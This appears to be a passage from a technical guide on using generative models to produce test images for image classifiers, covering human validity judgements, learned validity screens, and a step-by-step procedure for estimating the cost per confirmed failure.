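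Automatic screening reduces the number of images that people must inspect. If a perfect screen had removed every CIFAR-10 image that people did not accept as valid, inspections per confirmed failure would have dropped from 13.8 to 4.4 for the GAN and from 2.4 to 1.5 for diffusion. The break-even would rise from 137 to about 530 GPU-seconds. Generators that use little compute gain the most from a good screen because they produce the most invalid images.

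No such screen exists yet, but in *DEEPNAQQAL*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) trained a validity screen directly on people's verdicts. They froze the earlier layers of an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet and trained new final layers to separate valid from invalid images. They trained on images from the five test generators that Riccio and Tonella had studied, plus additional ImageNet images that 96 people judged. On held-out images from the same tools, the screen's verdicts matched people's on 98% of MNIST images, 86% of SVHN images and 96% of ImageNet images. GPT-5.1's verdicts, given a written definition of validity but no examples, matched on 78%, 75% and 92%.

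On digits, the screen adds almost nothing for a generator it has never seen. When the researchers left one tool out of the training data and tested on it, average agreement was 96% on MNIST and 82% on SVHN. Accepting every image would have done about as well, at 96% and 81%. A tester with a new generator should therefore first have people label a sample of its images. A few dozen labels may be enough to start with, since cutting the training data to a tenth lowered the pretrained version's accuracy by only about 1 to 3 percentage points.

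The screen checks whether an image is valid, not whether it matches its label. So it would help little with diffusion images of pizza, which were all valid, or with the GAN's teddy bears, most of which people rejected because they showed something else.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Decide how many images people can judge and what each judgement costs. Expert time can cost far more than the 18 cents in the example, and it then outweighs almost any difference in computing time.

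2. Check whether the classifier gives access to its gradients. If it does, start with a gradient-based search, such as HyNeA for a diffusion model or the method of Dunn and colleagues for a GAN. If only scores are available, use a random search or Mimicry's blending. An online service that charges per query favours tools that need few images.

3. For small, simple images such as digits, train a VAE and a conditional GAN. Both are cheap enough to try. With a StyleGAN, the truncation that Merabishvili and colleagues tested may raise the share of images that people accept.

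4. For photographs, look for a pretrained diffusion model that already draws the relevant classes well, and fine-tune it if necessary. Generate 50 ordinary images and show them to people before any search. If people can't recognise the class in these, the search will not improve matters. Where no suitable model exists, as may happen with medical or industrial images, the benchmark offers little guidance, because it includes no diffusion model trained from scratch. A GAN or a strong VAE trained on the tester's own images is then a reasonable first candidate.

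5. Estimate the generation time from the number of seeds, the expected rounds and the time per image. On the benchmark's card, one CIFAR-10 run with diffusion takes most of a day, and the small-step run on SVHN took more than four days. If that is too long, reduce the number of seeds or sampling steps before switching to another family.

6. Run a pilot with the two most promising generators, at two step sizes each. Have people judge about 30 recorded failures from every combination. That is enough to tell a confirmation rate of 7% from one of 43%, the gap between the GAN and diffusion on CIFAR-10, but not to separate the GAN's 44% on MNIST from the VAE's 36%. When the rates are that close, choose the generator that is easier to run.

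7. Calculate the cost for each combination from the pilot:

 cost per confirmed failure = (GPU-hours × price per hour + images judged × price per judgement) / confirmed failures

The cost also includes training time if the generator is not ready to use. Before the full budget goes to the lowest-cost combination, it is worth checking which wrong classes the classifier assigned to that combination's confirmed failures. If nearly all of them are pizzas labelled "trifle", part of the budget is better spent on other classes or on the second generator.
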